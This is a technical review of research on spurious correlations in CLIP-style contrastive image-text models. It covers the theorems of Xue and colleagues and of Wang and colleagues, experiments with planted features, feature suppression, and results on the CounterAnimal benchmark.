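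Xue and colleagues define the prompt for a class as the average of its features in the real world. A real cow is equally likely to stand on either background, so the "cow" prompt is $(1,0)$ and the "camel" prompt is $(-1,0)$. The model then chooses "cow" whenever

$$(1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2)\,z_{\text{core}}+(2p-1)\,z_{\text{spu}}>0$$

With $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$, $p$ near 1 and almost no variation in the grass, the weights are 2 for the core feature and 1 for the spurious feature. For a cow on sand, $z_{\text{spu}}$ is about −1, so the model is right when $z_{\text{core}}$ exceeds 0.5. For a cow, $z_{\text{core}}$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so this happens with probability $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%, where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$. For a cow on grass, $z_{\text{core}}$ only has to exceed −0.5, which happens with probability $\Phi(1.5)$, or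 93%. Overall accuracy after the shift is the average of the two.

| Classifier | Matched images | Mismatched images | Overall, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, used zero-shot | 93% | 69% | 81% |
| Supervised | at least 99% | at most 33% | at most 67% |
| Core feature only | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The contrastive model still uses the background, so it scores 24 points lower on mismatched images than on matched ones. But it gives the core feature twice the weight of the spurious one, whereas the supervised classifier gives the spurious feature at least 1.5 times the weight of the core one. The supervised classifier is more accurate on data like the training set, where almost every image is matched, so the contrastive model's advantage cannot come from being better at the basic task. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for supervised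 regression, in which relying on a spurious feature can improve results when the test data resemble the training data.

Variation in the core feature has opposite effects on the two methods. It makes the animal's shape a less reliable guide to the label, which pushes a supervised classifier towards the background. In contrastive training it raises the core weight, $1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$, where the 1 comes from the difference between cows and camels and $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$ comes from differences among cows. The loss contrasts each image with the captions of other images in the same class, so the encoders have to tell one cow from another, and grass that always looks the same doesn't help. Xue and colleagues call this intra-class contrasting. Raising $\sigma_{\text{core}}$ to 2 changes the core and background weights to 5 and 1. Overall accuracy is then almost equal to the best possible,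 which has itself dropped to 69% because the animals are harder to tell apart.

Supervised contrastive learning is a useful control because it never contrasts two images of the same class. It trains an image encoder to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart, and a separate classifier then uses the embeddings. In the two-feature model, this reduces the core weight to 1 and leaves the spurious weight at $2p-1$, so the two features count equally when $p$ is near 1. Accuracy on mismatched images is then 50%. Xue and colleagues report a value near zero in their appendix, but the expression in the proof approaches $\Phi(0)$, which is one half. The corrected figure still supports their explanation because it is 19 points below the contrastive model's 69%.

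The benefit also depends on using the model zero-shot. Training a linear probe on the embeddings is supervised learning, so Xue and colleagues expect it to bring back the preference for the background. They note that CLIP lost robustness when Radford and colleagues trained a probe on ImageNet. *From What to How* (2025) gives more direct evidence. In its experiments, CLIP resisted spurious features better with text prompts than with linear classifiers trained on its image embeddings. But the prompts did significantly worse on ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and on images with writing in them.

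A model trained contrastively on images alone cannot use text prompts, so it usually needs a classifier trained on labelled data. *On the Comparison between Multi-modal and Single-modal Contrastive Learning* (2024) compared the two methods on 100 artificial examples. After the distribution shift, accuracy approached 100% with multi-modal training and stayed around 50% with single-modal training.

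### Captions that leave out the variation

Real captions seldom describe an animal in full. Xue and colleagues model this by assuming that, with probability $\pi$, a caption describes how the cow differs from the average cow. Otherwise it gives only the class, as in "a photo of a cow". The core weight becomes $1+\pi\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$, and the spurious weight does not change.

If captions never mention the variation, $\pi$ is 0 and both weights are 1. The model then classifies a cow on sand correctly only when $z_{\text{core}}$ exceeds 1, which is its average value for cows. Accuracy on mismatched images falls from 69% to 50%, and overall accuracy falls from 81% to 74%. Between these extremes, with $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$, accuracy on mismatched images is

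$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\pi}{1+\pi}\right)$$

If half the captions mention the variation, this gives 63%, so the first half of the captions provides roughly two thirds of the benefit. The printed theorem has $\pi^2$ instead of $\pi$, which would give 58%, but the covariance in Xue and colleagues' appendix has $\pi$, and direct calculation confirms it. The two versions agree when captions always or never mention the variation.

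Describing the grass in more detail in the captions has no effect, and leaving it out would not help either. The prompt for "cow" has a zero for the background, so the covariance between grass in images and grass in captions never enters the score. The spurious weight comes from grass in images occurring with "cow" in captions, which happens whether or not the captions mention grass.

Even the 50% is better than the supervised classifier's 33% or less, so the two-feature model does not imply Xue and colleagues' claim that captions add no robustness when they are merely labels. That claim is based on a second model with many classes.

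### Features shared between classes

Typical pictures of trees have green leaves, so a model may treat green as part of being a tree. But bare trees also appear behind wolves and on ski slopes. A supervised classifier learns little about trees from a picture labeled "wolf". If a caption mentions the bare tree, however, contrastive training has an example of a tree without green. Xue and colleagues call this inter-class feature sharing.

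Their second model has $m$ pairs of features, each with one core and one spurious feature. Every pair defines two classes, one for each sign of the core feature, so there are $2m$ classes. In a picture of a given class:

- The core feature of its own pair has size 1, and its sign gives the class.
- The spurious feature of its own pair has size $\alpha$. Its sign always matches the class in training and is random after the shift.
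- The features of all other pairs are also present, with random signs and at a fraction $\beta$ of their usual size.

A large $\alpha$ makes the spurious feature easy to learn. A large $\beta$ means that classes share their features more strongly, like the trees behind the wolves. Xue and colleagues bound supervised accuracy after the shift by

$$50\%+\frac{2}{(1+\alpha^2)(1-\beta)^2-8}$$

For $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$, this comes to about 55%, which they round up to 60%.

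For the contrastive model, the covariance lemma again gives the weights. Leaving out a common factor, the core feature adds $A=1+(m-1)\beta^2$ to the similarity between an image and the right prompt. The 1 comes from the pictures in which the feature defines the class, and the rest comes from pictures of other classes. A spurious feature with the wrong sign subtracts $\alpha^2$. It gains nothing from the other classes, because there the two features of a pair vary independently. The similarity to a prompt from another pair is at most $\beta(A+\alpha^2)$, so the model is always right if

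$$A-\alpha^2>\beta(A+\alpha^2)$$

With $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$, $A$ must exceed 200, so $m$ must exceed 1,792. The contrastive model reaches 100% accuracy after the shift with about 1,800 feature pairs, which give about 3,600 classes. Without sharing ($\beta=0$), $A$ stays at 1, and the model always fails when the spurious feature is larger than the core feature.

The required number of pairs grows roughly with $\alpha^2$, and for $\alpha=2$ it is only 65. But the supervised bound gives no information at $\alpha=2$, because with $\beta=1/3$ it drops below 100% only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 5.1. The theorems therefore distinguish the two methods only when the spurious feature is much larger than the core one. In this model, both methods score 100% on data like the training set and differ only after the shift.

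Captions matter here too. Suppose a caption always mentions the feature that defines the class and mentions each other feature with probability $\pi$. The contrastive model then has 100% accuracy if $\pi$ is above a threshold and at most 50% if it is below:

$$\tilde\pi=\frac{1}{(m-1)\,\beta^2}\left(\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}\,\alpha^2-1\right)$$

With 5,000 pairs and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the threshold is about 36%, so a caption would have to mention about 3,600 of the picture's 10,000 features, which no web caption does. The proof also assumes that every combination of features appears in the training set. Xue and colleagues expect the result to hold with a large enough sample, but these thresholds are poor estimates for real data. The model is better evidence for the direction of the effect, namely that captions describing things other than the main subject can weaken spurious correlations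 in other classes.

### A stronger spurious feature

In the two-feature model, the core and spurious features both have average size 1. Wang and colleagues instead give the spurious feature average size $\mu$, so that $z_{\text{spu}}$ is centred on $\mu a$. They interpret a large $\mu$ as a background that takes up much of the image. This fits Abbasi and colleagues' finding that larger objects have more influence on CLIP's embeddings.

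The covariance lemma shows what happens as $\mu$ grows. The covariance between grass in images and "cow" in captions rises from $2p-1$ to $\mu(2p-1)$. The spurious feature of a cow on sand also changes, from about −1 to about $-\mu$. The model is therefore right about that cow when

$$(1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2)\,z_{\text{core}}>\mu^2(2p-1)$$

The square appears because a stronger feature gets a larger weight in training and also has a larger value in the test image. With $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$, $p$ near 1 and $\mu=2$, $z_{\text{core}}$ must exceed 2. Only 16% of cows on sand meet that condition, compared with 69% when $\mu=1$. Overall accuracy after the shift falls to 58%.

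Wang and colleagues' theorem gives different numbers. It requires $\mu$ to be at least $(\sigma_{\text{core}}^2+2)/2$, which is 1.5 when $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$, and concludes that the model gets at least about half of the mismatched images wrong. Their proof uses $2\mu p-1$ for the covariance instead of $\mu(2p-1)$, and it leaves the spurious feature of the test image centred on −1 instead of $-\mu$. The table compares accuracy on mismatched images under the two calculations:

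| Average size of the spurious feature | From the covariance | From Wang and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 1.41 | 50% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 50% |
| 2 | 16% | 31% |
| 3 | below 0.1% | 7% |

The two calculations agree at $\mu=1$, which is Xue and colleagues' case. Above that, the direct calculation always gives lower accuracy than Wang and colleagues' formula, because $\mu^2$ is larger than $2\mu-1$. Under the direct calculation, accuracy falls to 50% at $\mu=\sqrt2$, about 1.41, so the stated condition of 1.5 is stricter than necessary. Wang and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds after the correction.

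The two theorems are compatible because they cover different strengths of the same spurious feature. Including Xue and colleagues' caption probability $\pi$, the model does better than chance on mismatched images when

$$1+\pi\sigma_{\text{core}}^2>\mu^2(2p-1)$$

Xue and colleagues proved that the left side is always larger when $\mu=1$ and the captions mention any variation. When $\mu$ is large enough, the right side is larger, as in Wang and colleagues' theorem. At $\mu=2$ and $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$, even perfect captions raise accuracy on mismatched images only from 0.1% to 16%. Weakening the correlation in the training data, so that 75% of images are matched instead of nearly all, raises accuracy with perfect captions to 50%.

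Wang and colleagues say their theory shows that the CLIP objective "cannot offer additional robustness". This goes further than the theorem, which bounds the contrastive model's error without comparing it to a supervised classifier trained on the same data. A supervised classifier would probably do badly too. A stronger background lets it fit the matched images with smaller weights, and it already gets at most a third of mismatched images right when $\mu=1$. An accuracy of 16% could therefore still beat supervised training. The evidence for their broader claim comes from training experiments and from CounterAnimal, their benchmark of animal photographs.

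Their theorem also has only two classes, so it does not cover feature sharing. In Xue and colleagues' second model, a spurious feature ten times the size of the core feature does no harm if enough other classes share the features and the captions mention them. In the two-feature model, a spurious feature about 1.4 times the size of the core feature is enough to reduce accuracy on mismatched images to chance. The theorems do not settle which case is closer to a photograph of a cow on a beach, because they leave open quantities such as the size of $\mu$ for a typical background.

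### The simplifications behind both theorems

Both groups used linear encoders, which can only add up an image's features with fixed weights. A real image encoder has many nonlinear layers and might separate an animal from its background before weighting either. Grass might also be easier for it to detect than the shape of a cow, a difference the linear model leaves out because both features are given as inputs. Both groups also trained nonlinear networks on data with a planted spurious feature, but reached opposite conclusions.

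The linearised loss gives every mismatched pair the same weight. CLIP's loss gives more weight to mismatched pairs that are harder to distinguish from matched ones, which may include an image of one cow on a pasture paired with the caption for another. Nakada and colleagues measure similarity by the inner product to keep the theory simple, whereas CLIP uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the embeddings. The choice makes no difference at test time in the two-feature model, because the embeddings of the "cow" and "camel" prompts have the same length, but it could change what the encoders learn.

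*When to Align, When to Predict* (2026) provides some support for the simplified loss. It studies a related linear model in which the noise in the two kinds of data is correlated. The exact solution recovered the shared signal almost perfectly until the noise correlation reached about 0.75, and linear encoders trained with a CLIP-style loss failed only at similarly high correlations. The test does not cover nonlinear encoders.

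The prompts are idealised as well. Xue and colleagues base the "cow" prompt on the average cow in the real world, where backgrounds are random, although the model was trained on text in which cows go with grass. If the prompt instead used the average features of cows in the training data, it would imply grass. With $\mu=1$, $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$ and $p$ near 1, the weights would then change from 2 and 1 to 3 and 2, and accuracy on mismatched images would fall from 69% to 63%.

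## Training runs with a planted spurious feature

The theorems don't establish how strong a spurious feature is in practice, and this is hard to measure in ordinary web photographs. Researchers can avoid the problem by adding a spurious feature to the training images, so that they know how often it accompanies each class and what the captions say about it. Xue et al. and Wang et al. both did this, and each group's results agreed with its own theorem.

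### Digits on blue and red

Xue and colleagues trained models to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 in MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They gave 99.5% of the low digits a background in one of three shades of blue, and the rest a shade of red. For the high digits they swapped the colours. In the test set every digit was equally likely to appear on any of the six shades, so a model that used only the colour would score 50%.

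The captions were lists of numbers instead of sentences, with one number for the digit and another for the colour. The first number gave either the exact digit or only the average for that half of the digits, which is like a caption that reads "a low digit". The second likewise gave either the exact shade or only the general colour, such as "blue". The researchers varied how often each number was exact.

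When the captions usually gave the exact digit, the contrastive model was more accurate on the test set than a supervised classifier with the same type of image network. When the captions rarely did, its accuracy fell sharply and it lost this advantage. Whether the captions gave the exact background shade made little difference. The theorem predicts both results. The supervised classifier was the most accurate on new images with the training set's colours, so the contrastive model's advantage on the test set did not come just from being better at reading digits.

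The exact captions also contained information that the supervised classifier's labels lacked. A blue background suggests a low digit but doesn't distinguish a 2 from a 3, so the encoder has to learn the shapes to match an image with a caption that names the digit. The classifier had only two labels to predict, and the colour predicted them 99.5% of the time. A classifier trained to name all ten digits would also have to learn the shapes, and it might do just as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of detailed captions than for the value of the contrastive loss.

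### Real captions cut down to labels

Xue and colleagues also trained models on real photographs without planting a feature. They used COCO, which contains captioned everyday scenes with 80 object classes, and a subset of Conceptual Captions, which comes from web pages. The subset had 296,801 images in 316 ImageNet classes. They tested the models on ImageNet and five shifted versions of it.

To save computing time, they kept OpenAI's CLIP encoders fixed and trained only a small three-layer network on top of each. They repeated this at eleven network widths, which gave a line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift for each training method. At the same standard accuracy, the contrastively trained networks were more accurate under shift than the supervised ones. Replacing the captions with bare class labels reduced this advantage. Both methods used the same training images, so Shi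 and colleagues' objection to comparing models with different training data does not apply.

However, the contrastive networks had lower standard accuracy than the supervised networks and about the same accuracy under shift. Xue and colleagues acknowledged this and expected the advantage to become clearer with more data. In these runs, captions improved effective robustness but would have made little practical difference to a user. The fixed encoders had also already learned from OpenAI's web data, so the runs show more about how captions affect the use of CLIP's existing features than about which features an encoder learns.

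In another experiment, Xue and colleagues trained whole CLIP models from scratch on between a quarter and all of COCO. When they changed the loss so that it no longer contrasted an image with captions from the same class, robustness fell. This is the most direct test of intra-class contrasting, their explanation for the first theorem. They had not seen the effect in the small networks, which they thought might have had too little capacity.

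### ColoredCOCO

Wang and colleagues took nine object classes from COCO and assigned each a background colour. In the training set, 80% of a class's images had its assigned colour and the other 20% had one of ten other colours. In the shifted test set, objects appeared on colours assigned to other classes. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP in three ways. Two used the contrastive loss, one with captions that named only the object ("a photo of" the object) and one with captions that also named the background colour. The third was ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a new classifier.

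| Encoder | Fine-tuning | Standard test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None, used zero-shot | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Contrastive, object named | 95.7% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Contrastive, object and colour named | 94.1% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 94.4% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | None, used zero-shot | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Contrastive, object named | 97.9% | 21.0% |
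| ViT-B/16 | Contrastive, object and colour named | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Five of the six fine-tuned models scored below 11%, the accuracy of random guessing among nine classes, so they must have been choosing classes by colour. Wang and colleagues concluded that the contrastive loss did not make models meaningfully more robust than supervised fine-tuning did, whichever captions they used. The vision transformer (ViT-B/16) trained on object names is an exception, scoring 21.0% against 1.3% with supervised training. But the supervised model did better with the ResNet-50, so neither method was consistently better. The researchers also chose their training settings by accuracy on the standard test, which favours models that use the colour.

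The fine-tuned models could probably still recognise the objects. If the standard test had the same mix of colours as the training set, a model using colour alone would score about 82%, so a model that scored 94% must have recognised at least 70% of the objects on unassigned colours. The models failed when the background had the colour of another class, predicting that class instead of the object's.

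### Why both results can stand

The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Coloured digits | ColoredCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Untrained networks | OpenAI's CLIP |
| Images with the usual colour in training | 99.5% | 80% |
| Most detail that captions give about the object | The exact digit within its class | The class name |
| Colours in the shifted test | Random, so half match the class | Colours of other classes |
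| Score of a model that uses only colour | 50% | 0% |

The captions are probably the most important difference. In ColoredCOCO, no caption describes how one object differs from another of the same class. Half of the experiment on captions added the background colour, but Xue and colleagues found that this kind of detail helps little. ColoredCOCO therefore never tested the kind of captions that should help according to their theory. The theory still predicts a small lead for contrastive training when captions contain only class names, but ColoredCOCO showed no consistent lead.

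The test sets also exaggerate the difference between the failures. A model that relied entirely on colour would score at chance in the digit experiment and get everything wrong in ColoredCOCO. A plain colour behind the object may also be a stronger spurious feature than the theory of Xue and colleagues assumes. The theorem of Wang and colleagues covers stronger features like this.

Wang and colleagues also considered whether CLIP's text encoder failed to understand the captions well. To test this, they used coloured digits with captions that were exact codes for the digit's class and colour. In one version with ten classes, both the digit and the colour matched the label 90% of the time for the two classes tested. On random colours, accuracy on those two classes was 73.8% with contrastive training and 75.0% with supervised training. When the colours mostly matched the wrong class, accuracy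 was 48.0% and 52.1%, respectively.

These "perfect" captions contained only class names and colours, so the contrastive task became two classification tasks, one for the digit and one for the colour. The experiment effectively compared a classifier with the same classifier plus a second output for colour, so similar results are unsurprising. It confirms that naming the background does not help, but it does not test captions that describe differences within a class.

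### Why an easy feature can stop others from being learned

In ColoredCOCO, the models had apparently learned to recognise the objects but still relied on colour. An easy feature can also prevent an encoder from learning another feature, which researchers call feature suppression. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) studied this with SimCLR, a contrastive method that trains on images alone. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the encoder to match them.

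In one experiment, each picture contained two digits, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. When both were 20 pixels wide, a linear probe on the embeddings recognised the fixed-size digit 98.7% of the time. When the other digit was 80 pixels wide, this fell to 20.3%, compared with 16.5% for an untrained network. With supervised training, accuracy on the fixed-size digit stayed at 99%. Abbasi and colleagues found that large objects dominate the embeddings of trained CLIP models, and this experiment suggests that a large object can also affect what the encoder learns.

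The contrastive loss itself explains part of the effect. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the model gives to caption $j$ for image $i$. The image's share of the loss is $-\log p_{ii}$, and it changes with the similarities as follows:

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{ii}}=-\frac{1-p_{ii}}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{ij}}=\frac{p_{ij}}{\tau}\quad (j\neq i)$$

Training changes the encoders in proportion to these quantities. Once the model gives the right caption a probability near 1, both are near zero and training hardly changes the encoders, regardless of which feature the model used to find the caption.

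Suppose a batch has 1,024 image-caption pairs, and someone adds a random number to each image and the same number to its caption. At first the model assigns every caption the same probability, and the loss is $\ln 1024$, or 6.9. If there are 32 possible numbers (5 bits), about 32 captions share each one. Matching the numbers then gives the right caption a probability of about 1/32 and lowers the loss to about 3.5. The model can lower it further only by using something else, such as the objects in the picture. If there are a million possible numbers (20 bits), nearly every pair has its own. Matching the numbers then lowers the loss almost to zero, so learning about the objects can barely reduce it further.

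A larger batch contains more pairs of images that share a number, but each extra bit in the number halves how many do. To compensate, the batch would have to double with every bit, and Chen and colleagues found that the necessary size can soon exceed the whole dataset. In their experiments, attaching a few bits of random data to each image was enough to disable learning from the image. This effect is stronger than the arithmetic predicts, since many images would still share the same bits. Chen and colleagues suspect that the part of the loss that spreads the embeddings apart stops improving. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, was much less affected.

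Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, showed that better optimisation would not necessarily help. They proved that, for an idealised image-only loss with unlimited mismatched examples, an encoder can reach the minimum whether or not it represents a given feature. They also trained 33 encoders on pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with lower loss tended to represent colour better and shape and texture worse.

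### A matching number in the image and the caption

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested suppression in models trained on images and text. They printed a number across the top of each photograph and added the same number to the end of its captions. The number 101992, for example, appeared on a baseball photograph and in its captions. They fine-tuned CLIP on this data and trained VSE++, an older and smaller model, from scratch.

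The researchers scored the models on finding the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption, with a maximum combined score of 600. Both models got perfect scores when the test images and captions had matching numbers. Without the numbers, VSE++ scored close to zero and CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning. Adding numbers to only the images or only the captions did little or no harm, so the damage did not come from covering part of the picture. The more possible numbers there were, the worse the models did without them, as expected from the arithmetic above.

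A unique number is a much easier cue than a background. If 2% of the images in one of CLIP's batches of 32,768 showed grass, detecting the grass would still leave about 655 possible matches, and the model would have to learn other features to choose among them. This may be one reason why real CLIP models learn to recognise cows at all, even though they also use the grass. The experiment with numbers is an extreme case, so we can infer little from it about how much grass suppresses the shape of a cow.

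### Harder negatives and changed losses

One possible remedy is to give the model harder negatives, which are mismatched examples that closely resemble the matched one. Robinson and colleagues tried this in image-only training by choosing such examples more often and by lowering the temperature, which gives them more weight. The encoders got better at shape and texture but worse at colour. A second theorem explains this trade-off by showing that an encoder that minimises the idealised loss ignores any feature shared by all the examples it compares, because that feature cannot help tell them apart.

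Robinson and colleagues regarded this trade-off as a drawback because they wanted encoders to represent every feature. It could be an advantage when the spurious feature is known. For example, a batch containing only animals on grass would force the model to use the animals. But building such batches requires knowing which images share a background, and the theorem covers only features that are independent of one another.

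Their own remedy, implicit feature modification, makes every comparison harder by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. It lowers the similarity of the matched pair and raises the similarity of the mismatched ones:

$$-\log\frac{e^{(s_{ii}-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s_{ii}-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{(s_{ij}+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

The matched pair now needs an extra lead of $2\varepsilon$ before the loss gets equally close to zero, so training continues longer after the model has found an easy feature. When Robinson and colleagues averaged this loss with the ordinary one, accuracy improved on colour, shape and texture together. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the gain was small, from 80.4% to 81.1% at best.

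Bleeker and colleagues tested this loss on their numbered images, along with latent target decoding, which adds a second task. The model has to use its embedding of a caption to predict the embedding that a separate language model gives the same caption. An embedding that contained only the number would fail at this. The table shows retrieval scores on images and captions without numbers:

| Model and data | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | Latent target decoding added | Implicit feature modification added |
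|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

For CLIP, both methods recovered between a quarter and just over half of the lost score. For VSE++, latent target decoding recovered two thirds of the lost score on Flickr30k but only a fifth on COCO, and implicit feature modification recovered none. Implicit feature modification can probably help a model like CLIP keep features it already has more easily than it can help an untrained model learn new ones.

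*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) proposes training in stages, so that each stage adds features without damaging those already learned. It applies the method to image-only and image-text models, and contrasts it with implicit feature modification, which does not guarantee that the model keeps earlier features.

### Which details a caption needs

A study of sound gives the clearest evidence that a model can fail to learn a feature mentioned in its training captions. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) used contrastive training to add audio to a vision-language embedding model. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data raised the model's accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13% to 89%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotion in a voice from 34.8% to 21.1%.

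To raise accuracy on emotion, Tonmoy collected 29,428 clips with captions that mention it, but training on them made no difference. A typical caption described a man yelling and ducks in the background. The model could match the clip with its caption by the ducks alone, so it did not need to learn how the man sounded. Another collection had only 7,442 clips, in which actors spoke the same twelve sentences with different emotions. Training on it raised accuracy to 50.8%, because the model could no longer tell the clips apart by their words.

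Tonmoy then replaced the captions of the 29,428 clips with a set of 16 short ones that described only the tone of voice. Accuracy on emotion rose to 31.0%, from 22.1% with the original captions. Grouping clips with similar scenes in the same batch did not help, because the clips could still be told apart by small differences in their captions. This weakens the case for harder negatives chosen only by similarity. The gain from the new captions was only 1.9 points on less scripted speech, and the experiment used a single model. A set of only 16 captions is also close to a set of class labels, so the method resembles supervised training on emotion.

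More detailed captions helped in the digit experiment but not here, because the details described different things. Naming the exact digit made the model learn the shapes of digits, whereas mentioning ducks let it avoid learning about the voice. A caption's value therefore depends less on how many details it contains than on whether the model can find the right caption without using the core feature.

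Captions can also differ in ways unrelated to the meaning of the image. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) analyses this problem for medical scans. Suppose ten reports in a batch describe a scan equally well. A model that used only the medical content would give each a probability of 10%, and its loss could not fall below $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. CLIP's loss counts only one of the ten as correct, so the model can lower it further only by using cues that identify that report, perhaps a doctor's habitual wording. The paper concludes that zero-shot accuracy can fall while the training loss keeps improving. Intra-class contrasting also trains the model to separate similar examples, and it is useful only when the captions differ in the information they give about the core feature.

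A caption for a cow on grass should therefore describe the cow, for example as brown with a white face. Adding a red barn and a lake to the caption may help the model learn about barns and lakes, but those details could also be enough to identify the photograph without using much detail about the cow. More detail about the grass would make little difference. Rewriting captions also doesn't change the photographs, so a training set with almost no cows on beaches will still have almost none.

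## CounterAnimal: photographs of animals in unusual places

The backgrounds in ColoredCOCO were flat colours, and the models learned to rely on them during fine-tuning. The experiment therefore did not show how much an ordinary CLIP model relies on real backgrounds such as snow or grass. Wang and colleagues tested this with CounterAnimal, a set of wildlife photographs that they sorted by how well one CLIP model recognised each animal on different backgrounds.

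### How a CLIP model sorted the photographs

Wang and colleagues took animal names from ImageNet's classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife sightings. They removed by hand any photograph that had a wrong label, damaged pixels or more than one kind of animal, or in which the animal was largely hidden or did not fill most of the picture. They then labelled the backgrounds with 14 types, including water, snow, grass, sky, road and "human", which covers animals held in a hand.

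Next, they ran a CLIP model on every photograph, with the 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. The model was a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, an early LAION dataset. In such names the letter gives the size of the vision transformer, from B through L to H, and the number is the width of its image patches in pixels. If the model's accuracy on an animal varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, the researchers kept that animal. Photographs with its best background went into the easy set, and those with its worst went into the hard set. This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The table gives the selecting model's accuracy on some of them:

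| Animal | Easy background | Hard background |
|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow, 97.6% | Grass, 70.9% |
| Vulture | Sky, 87.8% | Tree, 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth, 56.9% | Human hand, 17.0% |
| Ptarmigan | Snow, 96.5% | Grass, 67.3% |
| Prairie chicken | Grass, 59.9% | Snow, 17.2% |
| Water snake | Water, 68.9% | Ground, 1.2% |

The two sets were sorted only by accuracy, although later papers, such as *SwordBench* (2026), often describe them as common and uncommon backgrounds. Wang and colleagues checked frequency afterwards by counting the backgrounds in the 100 images that best matched each class name in LAION-5B, a larger LAION dataset. The easy background was more frequent in 36 of the 44 classes they list. Ostriches, for example, stood on the ground in 30 images and in water in none. This supports the idea that CLIP learned these backgrounds from web data, although some counts are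 tiny, such as those for flamingos, which had one image in water and none against the sky.

The ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, two kinds of grouse, have opposite easy and hard backgrounds, so snow isn't harder than grass for every animal. But ptarmigans are white in winter and mostly brown in summer, so the birds look different in the two sets. Arctic foxes also change colour, and the model's accuracy on them fell from 67.5% on snow to 26.1% on grass. Ptarmigans and Arctic foxes each appeared about as often on grass as on snow in the LAION-5B images, so their colour change may explain the accuracy gap better than the background does.

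### Results for other CLIP models

Averaged over the 45 classes, the selecting model's accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy set to 37.0% on the hard set, a drop of 30.2 points. Some of this drop comes from the selection itself. Wang and colleagues chose the best and worst backgrounds using the same photographs and the same model, so any background on which the model did badly by chance was more likely to end up in the hard set. Models that played no part in the selection give better evidence:

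| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp (curated) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

All the CLIP models in the main comparison did worse on the hard set, and even the best lost 6.6 points. Individual classes were less consistent. The ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M recognised 85.0% of beavers on grass, their "hard" background, but only 75.7% of those in water.

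The wording of the prompt also affected the size of the drop. Wang and colleagues had selected the photographs with a single prompt, "A photo of" followed by the class name. When they used the average of OpenAI's 80 templates instead, the drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points for the model used to select the photographs, and from 15.1 to 12.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. They concluded that the selection had overfitted mainly to the prompt.

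MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, which answer questions in text, dropped by only 8.3 and 10.0 points. But they recognised fewer than half of the animals in the easy set, even when choosing from 20 names. All these models date from before 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Are ImageNet models more robust?

Wang and colleagues also tested 15 ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet. Their drops in accuracy ranged from 7.7 points for a large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to 20.3 points for AlexNet, from 2012. The researchers concluded that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to the spurious features in CounterAnimal.

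The comparison favours the ImageNet models because they trained on labelled photographs of all 45 animals and of the species most easily confused with them. An ImageNet ViT-B/16 scored 85.0% on the easy set, whereas OpenAI's CLIP model with the same architecture scored 73.1%. More accurate models usually lose less accuracy on the hard set, so it is fairer to compare models with similar easy-set scores. OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 scored 85.4% on the easy set but 70.3% on the hard set, about 5 points below the ImageNet model's 75.0%.

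That lead could come from using a CLIP model's errors to select the photographs. Wang and colleagues provide the necessary control in an appendix. They repeated the whole procedure with an ImageNet ResNet-50 as the selecting model and called the result CounterAnimal-I. This table compares the drops of OpenAI's CLIP models and ImageNet models on both tests, in points:

| Architecture | CounterAnimal, CLIP | CounterAnimal, ImageNet | CounterAnimal-I, CLIP | CounterAnimal-I, ImageNet |
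|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 27.7 |
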